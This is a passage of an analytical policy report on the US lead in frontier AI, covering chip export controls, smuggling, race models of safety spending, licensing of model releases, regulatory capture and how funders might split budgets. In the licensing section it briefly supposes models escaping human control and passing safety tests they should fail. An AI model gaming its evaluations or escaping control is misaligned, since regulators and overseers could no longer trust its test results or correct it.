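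Ding's argument about *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy or army, is stronger. Anthropic expects armies to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Even if AI improves very quickly, organisations may take years to reorganise around it. If so, a lead of 12 to 24 months in the best model would add less to national power than Anthropic expects, and the long-term drawbacks of the controls would matter more.

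Ding also doubts that China would win if its models were merely as good. China has strong cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. Ding also rejects the idea that there are only two possible futures, and quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think exported internet infrastructure is unlikely to make governments more repressive if they have not already embraced authoritarianism. This partly addresses the fear that repression will spread abroad, but not the fear that it will increase inside China.

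Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make the outcome safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But the passage Ding quotes is about adding teams rather than the size of the lead, and in that model a longer lead makes the race safer when capabilities are public. The later model by Stafford and colleagues supports Ding better. In it, a moderate lead is dangerous, and the United States could pass through one on its way to a 24-month lead.

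### Did the controls lengthen the lead?

The early evidence was mixed. Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) examined China's chipmaking, its models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. It found that China's chipmaking was weak but its models were competitive. Miller, a historian of the chip industry, was unsure whether the controls' effects would last.

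The gap in chip production has probably widened since. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. The table shows McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output if it made far more chips than most analysts expected.

| Year | Huawei AI chips, high estimate | Total computing power compared with Nvidia's |
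|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

McGuire's middle estimate is half as many chips. The high estimate may be closer for 2025, since *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put that year's output at 805,000. Much of that output used chip parts that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the controls. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million of these parts, so Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 overstates what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

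McGuire also warned that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, little more than 1% of McGuire's scenario. This is partly because Beijing told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but if China had wanted better chips as soon as possible, it would probably have let in more H200s.

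The gap in models hasn't widened along with the gap in chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November about half as far behind the frontier as DeepSeek-R1 had been in early 2025. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, but there is no way to observe that.

One explanation is that restricted chips reached Chinese companies anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them ended up in China. The estimate comes from the firm's private data, but public trade figures support part of it. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary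 servers account for some of the difference, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of these shipments in 2026. In one smuggling case that Grunewald describes, $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed a little over 100 megawatts of power. At that ratio, $11 billion worth would need about 0.4 to 0.5 gigawatts, so the public figures for 2026 account for roughly a third of the SemiAnalysis estimate. The rest may have arrived in earlier years or by other routes.

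Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A rough calculation shows what the United States could gain by cutting them off:

1. The computing power behind a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so losing half of one's compute is like losing about six months of growth.
2. The tenfold American advantage is worth about 19 months of growth on the same measure, but the American lead in models is only about seven months. A month's advantage in compute has therefore bought a little over a third of a month in models.
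3. If that ratio holds, halving China's compute would add about two months to the lead. If compute counted in full, it would add six.

Perfect enforcement would then produce a lead of roughly 9 to 13 months, which barely reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range. For the lead to reach 24 months, stopping distillation would have to have a large effect, or the American advantage would have to compound as Anthropic expects.

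### China's drive for its own chips

Critics worry that the controls will speed up Chinese chip development and so weaken America's position in the long run. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that China responded by stepping up its subsidised chip programmes, which could produce technology better than today's best. Chinese state media make a similar argument. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, credits tighter American controls with accelerating China's self-sufficiency. Its examples include the memory maker CXMT, whose revenue rose 613% in a year, though a worldwide memory shortage explains part of that increase.

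Supporters answer that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, points out that Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance came before the chip controls. Anthropic says the same of China's big chip investment funds. Both sides could be right, because China already wanted its own chips but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were on course to dominate China's AI server market by June 2026, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). Eye on China estimates that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025.

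These market shares are weak evidence of technical progress. Huawei's share would rise even if its chips stayed the same, because Washington and Beijing have both kept Nvidia out of much of the market. US controls on chip exports give Huawei more buyers, but US controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make. If the aim is to slow Chinese chipmaking, strict controls on machines seem more effective than strict controls on chips.

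Some people would sell China more chips to keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's software, a position that Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes and rejects. The risk that those developers switch to Chinese chips probably matters little before 2028, since McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Over ten years the risk is much larger, so a funder's view of the controls should depend partly on whether AI will have its main effects soon, as Anthropic expects, or over decades, as Ding expects.

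### Raising one rival's price

Export controls also raise the cost of computing power for Chinese companies, which have to pay a smuggler, rent from a foreign data centre or use slower chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. If the two chips had the same price, a company using the 910C would pay about 1.7 times as much for the same work.

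*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models how such prices affect safety. Competing developers divide their computing power between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A higher price for everyone leads them to buy less computing power for both. If performance grows in proportion to compute and safety grows with its square root, then when every developer halves its compute for both, performance falls by 50% and safety by only 29%, so the race becomes safer. If safety responds faster to compute than performance does, a higher price makes the race more dangerous.

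Export controls raise the price for one competitor. The following invented example, simpler than the paper's model, shows what that can do. Two American companies and one Chinese company compete. Company $i$ buys $x_i$ units of compute for performance and $y_i$ for safety, at a price of $r_i$ each. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its system works with probability $y_i/(x_i+y_i)$. Winning with a working system is worth 1, so the company maximises

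$$\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\cdot\frac{y_i}{x_i+y_i} - r_i(x_i+y_i).$$

In equilibrium, a company whose chance of winning is $w_i$ accepts a disaster risk of

$$\frac{1-w_i}{2-w_i}.$$

A company almost sure to win therefore takes hardly any risk, while one with almost no chance of winning accepts a risk of nearly 50%. Safety and performance respond equally to compute here, so raising the price of compute for every company would change nothing. In the table, only the Chinese company's price rises.

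| Chinese company's price | Its chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if an American company wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 33% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 17% | 45% | 37% | 38% |
| 2 times | 5% | 49% | 34% | 35% |
| 2.25 times or more | 0% | – | 33% | 33% |

The controls make the Chinese company more reckless, but it wins less often, and the American companies become a little more careful. The overall risk can't fall below 33%, the level that two evenly matched American companies produce by competing with each other. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can reduce the risk almost to zero. Export controls can't do this because they help several American companies at once.

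Two assumptions in the example favour the controls. The first is that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the Chinese company's extra recklessness matters only if it wins. If it could also cause a disaster after losing, the controls might raise the overall risk. The second is that the Chinese company never responds by developing its own chips. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a more productive developer is often better for overall safety than subsidising the others, but this supports the controls only while American developers are more productive.

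### Bargaining and tracked chips

A government that tracks chips to stop smuggling can also use the records to check compliance with a treaty. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The November rule already requires chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Records of where chips are and who uses them would give inspectors much of what they need to enforce a limit on training runs.

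But the records would belong to the American side. China would have little reason to trust devices that American law had introduced to keep chips away from it, and Ding warns that tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation just when checks built into chips were becoming useful. A treaty would probably need devices that both governments had designed or inspected, and would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

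The new limits on rental could also make Chinese AI harder to observe. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) argues that when Chinese labs rent chips abroad, the United States can monitor their work and cut off their access almost instantly, and that renting slightly reduces China's motivation to use its own chips. Their firm's customers include the chip industry, which profits from selling the chips that are rented out, but the point about monitoring seems right, because a lab that moves its training from Malaysia to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia is harder for any foreign government to see.

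The bureau decides licences case by case, so it could keep some of this visibility by licensing a data centre to serve a Chinese lab on condition that the centre reports any training run above a certain size. The arrangement would be more neutral if the centre reported to an international body and American labs accepted the same condition. Washington could still switch off the Chinese lab's supply, so the lab would probably use such a centre only for work it was willing to lose.

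The United States could also offer China chips in return for verified limits on what Chinese companies train, much like the exchange of knowledge for restraint that Stafford and Trager propose. When Trump opened sales of the H200, he announced that the government would take a quarter of the proceeds, but he set no such limits. Anthropic expects a larger lead to make China more willing to bargain, and it may be right. But the United States would have less reason to make concessions if it were 24 months ahead, and both governments would have to want an agreement.

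## Does licensing lock in the companies already ahead?

Chip export controls treat companies differently by nationality. A licensing requirement applies to every company under one government, including the leader, so it could slow the leader as well as protect it. People who say licensing entrenches the leader expect the government to give permits most readily to companies that already have money, lawyers and an established record with officials.

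### Permission before release

A licence, meaning permission to train or release a model, differs from other rules mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| Requirement | What the company does | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tells the government what it is building | The release goes ahead |
| Reporting | Discloses test results or incidents | The release goes ahead |
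| Audit | Lets an outsider check its work | The release goes ahead |
| Power to block | Releases the model unless an agency objects | The release goes ahead |
| Licence | Applies and waits for approval | The company keeps waiting |

An understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through if models can be released unless it blocks them, and will delay safe ones if models need a licence before release.

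*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing. It proposed that governments develop safety standards and require developers to register and report. If models became dangerous enough, governments could also require a licence to deploy them widely, as they do for drugs, and possibly to develop them.

One argument for licensing development is that a deployment licence comes too late for some dangers. A thief could steal a model before its release, and a company could use a model internally without selling it. A development licence might require strong security and a risk assessment before each training run. There are precedents in the United States, where builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most laboratories that hold highly dangerous germs must register and accept inspections.

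Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and warned that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. Seven of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although their participation did not commit their employers to the proposal.

### Who needs a permit now

The United States has no AI licensing law, but its government has been approving model releases since June. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order expressly does not impose mandatory licensing, and Just Security notes that a president could not do so without a law from Congress.

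Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos ten days later, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch 12 days later. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

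The government reportedly finalised its rules in August but kept them secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the rules were still unpublished on 13 October, so outsiders did not know which models they covered.

Several bills would put the government's role into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most recent, of which only the MONITOR Act requires approval before release.

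| Bill | Sponsors | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government testing inside companies, with a power to block |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Checks by independent verifiers, with a power to block |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Government testing before release |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Casar, Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders | A permit to work on "advanced" AI |

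None of them has passed, and a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

China comes closer to a formal licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that this registration process became a licensing regime with a government veto over AI products. But the regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the process has not limited the market to a few companies. The tests are largely about what a service may say, and a small company can probably pass them more cheaply than a test for catastrophic risk. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would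 not restrain a leading Chinese company that used its best model only internally.

In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of their most powerful models, but they don't need its approval before releasing them. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

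### The cost of waiting

Getting a permit takes time as well as money, and the delay usually hurts newcomers more. A start-up that has one product and spends $10 million a month would lose $30 million during a three-month review, while OpenAI could keep selling its previous model. Followers that learn from released models would also have to wait longer. If a company needs three months to catch up with a new model by distillation, a one-month review of that model would put the company four months behind.

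The best measurement of how compliance costs affect competition comes from a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook gaining share.

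The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The GDPR does not require a permit, so the study shows only what happens when customers worry about whether a small supplier complies. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals and banks bought only from companies that seemed sure to keep their licences. But 17% is a modest change for a market with as few serious competitors as AI. Going from three equal companies to two would raise the same index by 50%.

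Drugs are a closer comparison, because a company needs approval for each product. In 1962, an American law began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman counted about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so the law was probably only part of the cause. Lacy Glenn Thomas later found that regulation badly damaged research productivity at small American firms but did only moderate harm at large ones. The large firms more than made up for that harm with extra sales, because they faced less competition.

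This is good evidence that licensing can favour big companies, but the effect in AI should be smaller if reviews take weeks. Drug trials take years and can cost more than a small company is worth. If AI reviews required long trials of each model, the comparison with drug trials would be much more worrying.

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Anthropic (2026) proposes rules only for developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three tiers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Any developer above $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register and commission an annual audit. The third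 tier was for the largest developers.

Thresholds protect start-ups better than they protect the companies most likely to overtake the leader. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research is still small next to OpenAI, but it would face the full cost of a licence just as it was becoming a serious competitor. Fees that rose with revenue would help, as would the government support for smaller applicants that Anderljung and colleagues suggest, but neither would shorten the wait for a licence.

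### Rules written by the companies they govern

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors might earn each of three companies $300 million a year and cost each of 90 million customers $10 a year. The companies will hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer will write to a politician about $10. Economists call the result *regulatory capture*.

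One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities. When Stigler wrote, it had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But the board also controlled fares, and its job was partly to limit competition. When the United States abolished those controls, new airlines entered the market even though they still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. A licence that depends on whether a model is safe should harm competition less than one that depends on whether the market needs another company.

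Support for AI licensing partly fits Stigler's theory. OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, when no rival model matched GPT-4. By June 2026 it was in a close race and wanted an evaluator that could not block releases. It also wanted that evaluator to be a civilian agency, whereas the White House had chosen the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 later that month, it said it did not believe such government vetting "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

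On 10 June, the day after Fable 5 took the top spot in Epoch AI's index, Anthropic published its proposal to let the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic had probably been working on the proposal for some time, though the timing looks suspicious. The proposal is also weaker than a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares it to aviation regulation, but an aircraft maker needs a certificate before selling a plane. Anthropic's main option would let an agency act only after finding a violation.

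The strongest opposition comes from investors in smaller companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the government to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone (Perault and McCune, 2025, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*). Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, had earlier accused big technology companies of using Senate forums to promote licences that would largely cut out competitors. In July 2026, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini discussed the danger that a few labs would dominate AI if governments restricted open models (*Ben Horowitz*).

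The firm would profit from lighter rules. Its allies include large companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which joined it in a public push for open-source AI, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic replied that open models could be dangerous, and critics then accused them of seeking regulatory capture. Both sides' positions match their commercial interests fairly well, so neither side's support or opposition is good evidence of what licensing would do.

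An independent licensor could limit capture, but it would need experts, most of whom work for the companies. Anderljung and colleagues recommend consulting many interest groups, rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. Anthropic suggests paying outside evaluators from a common fund and randomly assigning the highly rated ones to companies, so that no company can choose a lenient one. These rules would make favours harder to trade, but they would not help much if the licensor had to rely on the leading companies to explain how to recognise a dangerous model.

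### Officials who can choose

A licensor with wide discretion can favour companies it trusts, which are usually the ones it has dealt with before. In 2026, however, discretion first hurt the leading company, Anthropic. The Commerce Department acted against it three days after Fable 5 took the lead, and the Defense Department had been fighting it in court and in public since February. The Center for American Progress thinks the Commerce Department's action may have been legitimate, but says that secrecy and the government's record of punishing opponents leave little reason to trust it.

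The Center also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving the model of a competitor his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute adds that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including limits on speech. Discretion therefore helps whichever company pleases the licensor, even one far behind, so it could make licensing leader-specific.

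Clear criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. In June, four members of Congress from both parties asked what criteria the government would use to restore access to Anthropic's models, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). In August, senators asked for "a public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Anthropic's proposal includes three protections that legislators could combine:

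- The agency would have to persuade a court before it could impose a penalty or a ban.
- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, and not on its own view of the risk.
- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could appeal.

Medical devices provide some evidence that published criteria speed up approval. Ariel Dora Stern compared how long American regulators took to approve the first high-risk device of each kind with how long they took to approve later ones. The first took 7.2 months longer, an increase of 34%. How new the technology was made little difference, but approval was considerably faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. In AI, the leader usually has the first model of its kind, so a regulator without guidelines might delay the leader most and then use what it learned to approve followers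 faster, which would shorten the lead. But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new market, and earlier studies of drugs had found that the first company gained an advantage from regulation, so the effect could go either way.

Clear criteria are hard to write for the worst risks, such as a model escaping human control, because the tests for them are not settled. If the law let officials refuse a licence only after a failed test, a model that was good at passing tests would get one. Letting officials use their judgement instead would bring back the opportunity for favouritism.

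Expiry dates can limit the damage from a bad decision. A one-year permit makes even an established company justify its permit again. A refusal could lapse after 60 days unless a court upheld it, so officials couldn't hold a model back indefinitely. The licensing law could expire after five years, which would prompt legislators to check how many companies still held permits. But if a refusal lapsed because a court was slow, a company could release a dangerous model, so the deadline should probably be longer when the suspected harm would be irreversible.

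### When the licence binds the leader

Licensing limits the leading company more directly than the other five measures do. Alignment research gives the leader a safer system, and strong security protects its model, but a licensor can order the leader to stop. The government did this to Anthropic in June through export controls.

A licence can also correct a developer's incentives. A licensor applying society's standard would refuse systems that are safe enough for the developer but not for everyone else. If every American company needed a licence to train above a certain level, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by waiting, because all would face the same rule.

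A chief executive planning to seize power might not need to release anything, so a deployment licence would offer little protection. Regulators would also have to control training or internal use. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards this, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and the leading company could change several times in that period.

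The licensor could have bad aims. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, a cabinet secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and have complete access to the companies' data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). A good secretary could stop a reckless company, but a president who wanted to seize power could use the same office to get the best models first. Licensing therefore makes a bad government more dangerous unless courts and legislators can overrule the licensor.

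No national licence binds a foreign leader. An American licence that delayed training would have these effects on the lead:

| Leading company | Nearest rival | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| American | Another licensed American company | About the same |
| American | An American newcomer | Longer |
| American | A Chinese company | Shorter |
| Chinese | An American company | Longer |

Licensing protects the leading companies as a group from newcomers, but it doesn't protect the first company from the second. Between countries, it slows the country that adopts it, whereas American chip controls are meant to slow other countries.

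Whether licensing is worth that drawback depends on how much it improves the leader's conduct. Suppose there is an 85% chance that an American company leads and a 15% chance that a Chinese one does. The outcome is worth 80 points with an unlicensed American leader, 90 with a licensed one and 60 with a Chinese one. The licence adds 10 points if an American company leads, or 8.5 on average. If it also raises the chance of a Chinese leader to 20%, the average gain falls by 1.5 points to 7.

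With these values, the licence would do harm only if it raised the chance of a Chinese leader by more than 28 percentage points. If the outcome under a Chinese leader were worth nothing, the threshold would be 9 points. A deployment licence should change that chance much less than a training licence, because companies can keep training while they wait for approval.

A government can bar a foreign company from selling a model in the country, but this doesn't slow the company's research. If the company publishes the weights, people in the country can still get the model.

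## How should a portfolio be tilted when the leader is unknown?

Most funders pay for more than one measure. A foundation might support alignment research and security grants in the same year, and a government can run chip export controls alongside incident reporting. Both have to decide how much of their budget to move from one class of measure to another (the *tilt*) before they know who will lead or how the leader will behave.

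### A careful leader and a reckless one

Suppose one of two actors will lead when AI becomes dangerous. The world has a 70% chance of a good outcome if the leader is A, who is careful, and a 30% chance if it is B, who is reckless. The chance that A leads is $p$. A funder can spend its whole budget on a neutral measure, such as a published method for detecting when models lie, or on an entrenching one, such as security that keeps a rival state away from the leader's model. The entrenching measure gives A more time to be careful, but it also frees B from competitors who might have restrained it. All the numbers are invented, and the gains are in percentage points.

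| Measure | Gain if A leads | Gain if B leads | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +4 | +4 | 4 |
| Entrenching | +10 | −8 | $18p - 8$ |

The last entry comes from $10p - 8(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 8/18, or 0.44, and exceeds 4 when $p$ is above 12/18, or 0.67. Between those two values, the entrenching measure does good on average, but funding the alternative does more. So showing that export controls or strong security are better than nothing doesn't settle whether to fund them.

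By the earlier estimate, a company six months ahead has a 15–60% chance of spending most of that time on safety. If that range reasonably approximates $p$, the entrenching measure's expected gain lies between −5.3 and +2.8 points, and the neutral measure is better across the whole range.

With other numbers the threshold moves. If the entrenching measure adds $a$ points under A and subtracts $b$ under B, and the neutral measure adds $n$, the entrenching one is better when

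$$p > \frac{n+b}{a+b}.$$

Security that also kept out criminals might subtract only 2 points under B, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5 if companies trade most of the neutral measure's safety gain for performance, so that it adds only 1 point.

### Choosing without a probability

Some funders won't estimate $p$ or don't trust the estimate they are given. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes two rules for such cases. Under *maximin*, the funder picks the option whose worst result is best. Under *minimax regret*, the funder works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

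Let $x$ be the share of the budget spent on the entrenching measure, and suppose for now that each measure's effect is proportional to its funding. The portfolio then gains $4 + 6x$ points if A leads and $4 - 12x$ if B leads.

- The worst result always comes under B, so maximin sets $x$ to zero.
- If A leads, the best choice with hindsight was to put everything into the entrenching measure, for 10 points, so the regret is $6(1-x)$. If B leads, the best choice was all neutral, and the regret is $12x$. The two are equal at $x = 1/3$, where the largest regret is 4 points.

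A funder that could buy only one measure would risk a regret of at least 6 points. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that if the largest possible regrets from the two all-or-nothing choices are $M_1$ and $M_2$, splitting the budget cuts the largest regret to $M_1M_2/(M_1+M_2)$, here $12 \times 6/18 = 4$. Manski explains the benefit as a balance between two mistakes. Putting everything into one measure rules out one mistake but leaves the other at full size, whereas splitting the budget allows either mistake but makes each smaller.

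With a third of the money in the entrenching measure, the portfolio gains 6 points under A and nothing under B, so it only just passes the outcome test, which is a coincidence of these numbers. Its expected gain is $6p$, which is 3 points at $p = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $p = 0.15$, against 4 for the neutral measure alone. A funder would accept this lower gain to guard against a careful leader arriving and getting too little help. A funder that trusts the 15–60% range has no reason to do so, because the neutral measure has a higher expected gain throughout that range.

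*Robust decision-making* is a looser method for the same problem. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes it as a way to reach better decisions without better predictions, by testing strategies against a very large number of plausible futures. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends it for AI, because a plan that rests on one forecast tends to end either in gridlock, when people dispute the forecast, or in failure, when the forecast is wrong. A very small version of the test, with five futures, looks like this:

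| Future | All neutral | 20% entrenching | 33% entrenching | All entrenching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader | 4 | 5.2 | 6 | 10 |
| Reckless leader | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | −8 |
| Careful leader, most of the neutral gain spent on performance | 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 10 |
| Reckless leader, most of the neutral gain spent on performance | 1 | −0.8 | −2 | −8 |
| Careful leader that wastes its longer lead | 4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0 |

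The all-neutral portfolio never does harm, but it misses 9 points in the third row. Minimax regret over all five futures puts 43% into the entrenching measure, up from 33%, only because the list now includes futures in which neutral measures do poorly. The result depends on which futures are listed, and a funder could get almost any answer by adding an extreme one. The table is more useful for finding the futures in which a portfolio fails than for choosing the split.

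### When each extra dollar does less

So far the expected-value rule has been all or nothing, because each measure's effect grew in proportion to spending. Usually the first million pays for the best projects and later millions for worse ones. Suppose instead that effects grow with the square root of spending. The expected gain is then

$$4\sqrt{1-x} + (18p-8)\sqrt{x}.$$

Write $g$ for $18p - 8$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x/(1-x) = (g/4)^2$, so the best share is

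$$x = \frac{g^2}{g^2+16}$$

when $g$ is positive, and zero otherwise. The expected gain at that share is $\sqrt{g^2+16}$.

| $p$ | Best share for the entrenching measure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 or less | 0% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 4.9 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 7.5 |

The best share is very sensitive to $p$, but choosing a somewhat wrong share changes the outcome little. Someone who puts $p$ at 0.5 and someone who puts it at 0.6 will disagree about a quarter of the budget, yet each would expect to lose only about 0.3 points by adopting the other's portfolio. Funders who are that close should probably work on improving each measure rather than argue about the split.

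Minimax regret gives 14% here instead of 33%, because a small amount of entrenching spending already provides a good part of its benefit under A.

These shares apply to the whole field's spending. A small funder barely changes that total, so it should fund whichever kind of measure is below its best share rather than split its own money in the ideal proportions. Suppose $p = 0.6$, so that the field's best share for entrenching measures is 33%. If the field now puts 10% into them, the next dollar does twice as much there as in neutral measures, and a small funder should give all its money to entrenching ones. If the field puts in 60%, the next dollar does 1.7 times as much in neutral measures, and the funder should give all its money to those.

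### Backing a favourite

A leader-specific measure, such as a subsidy for A alone, works by raising $p$. The overall chance of a good outcome is $70p + 30(1-p)$, or $30 + 40p$, so raising $p$ by 5 percentage points adds 2 points. The neutral measure adds 4 for the same money. Backing A is therefore better only if it would raise $p$ by more than 10 points, which is a lot for one funder when two companies are nearly tied.

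Other funders also have favourites. Suppose a second funder with the same budget thinks B is the careful one. Each moves $p$ by 5 points in its preferred direction, so $p$ stays the same. If both had bought neutral measures, each would have gained up to 8 points by its own estimate.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the same example of two colleagues, one planning to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and the other $1,000 to a gun control charity. They would do better by sending the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal also works with unequal sums if the larger donor redirects only the amount that the smaller donation would cancel. It can still work when they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each expects the opposed donations to produce a net gain worth $500 to their own side. The swap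 then makes sense for both if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own cause.

AI donors have already spent against each other. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a group funded by OpenAI investors spent $7.6 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored AI regulation, in a 2026 Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million for him. A third candidate, Micah Lasher, won (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). The donors were fighting about regulation, not about which company should lead, but spending on rival leaders can cancel out in the same way. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start, and that opponents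 can often derail a conspicuous spending effort with a fraction of the money.

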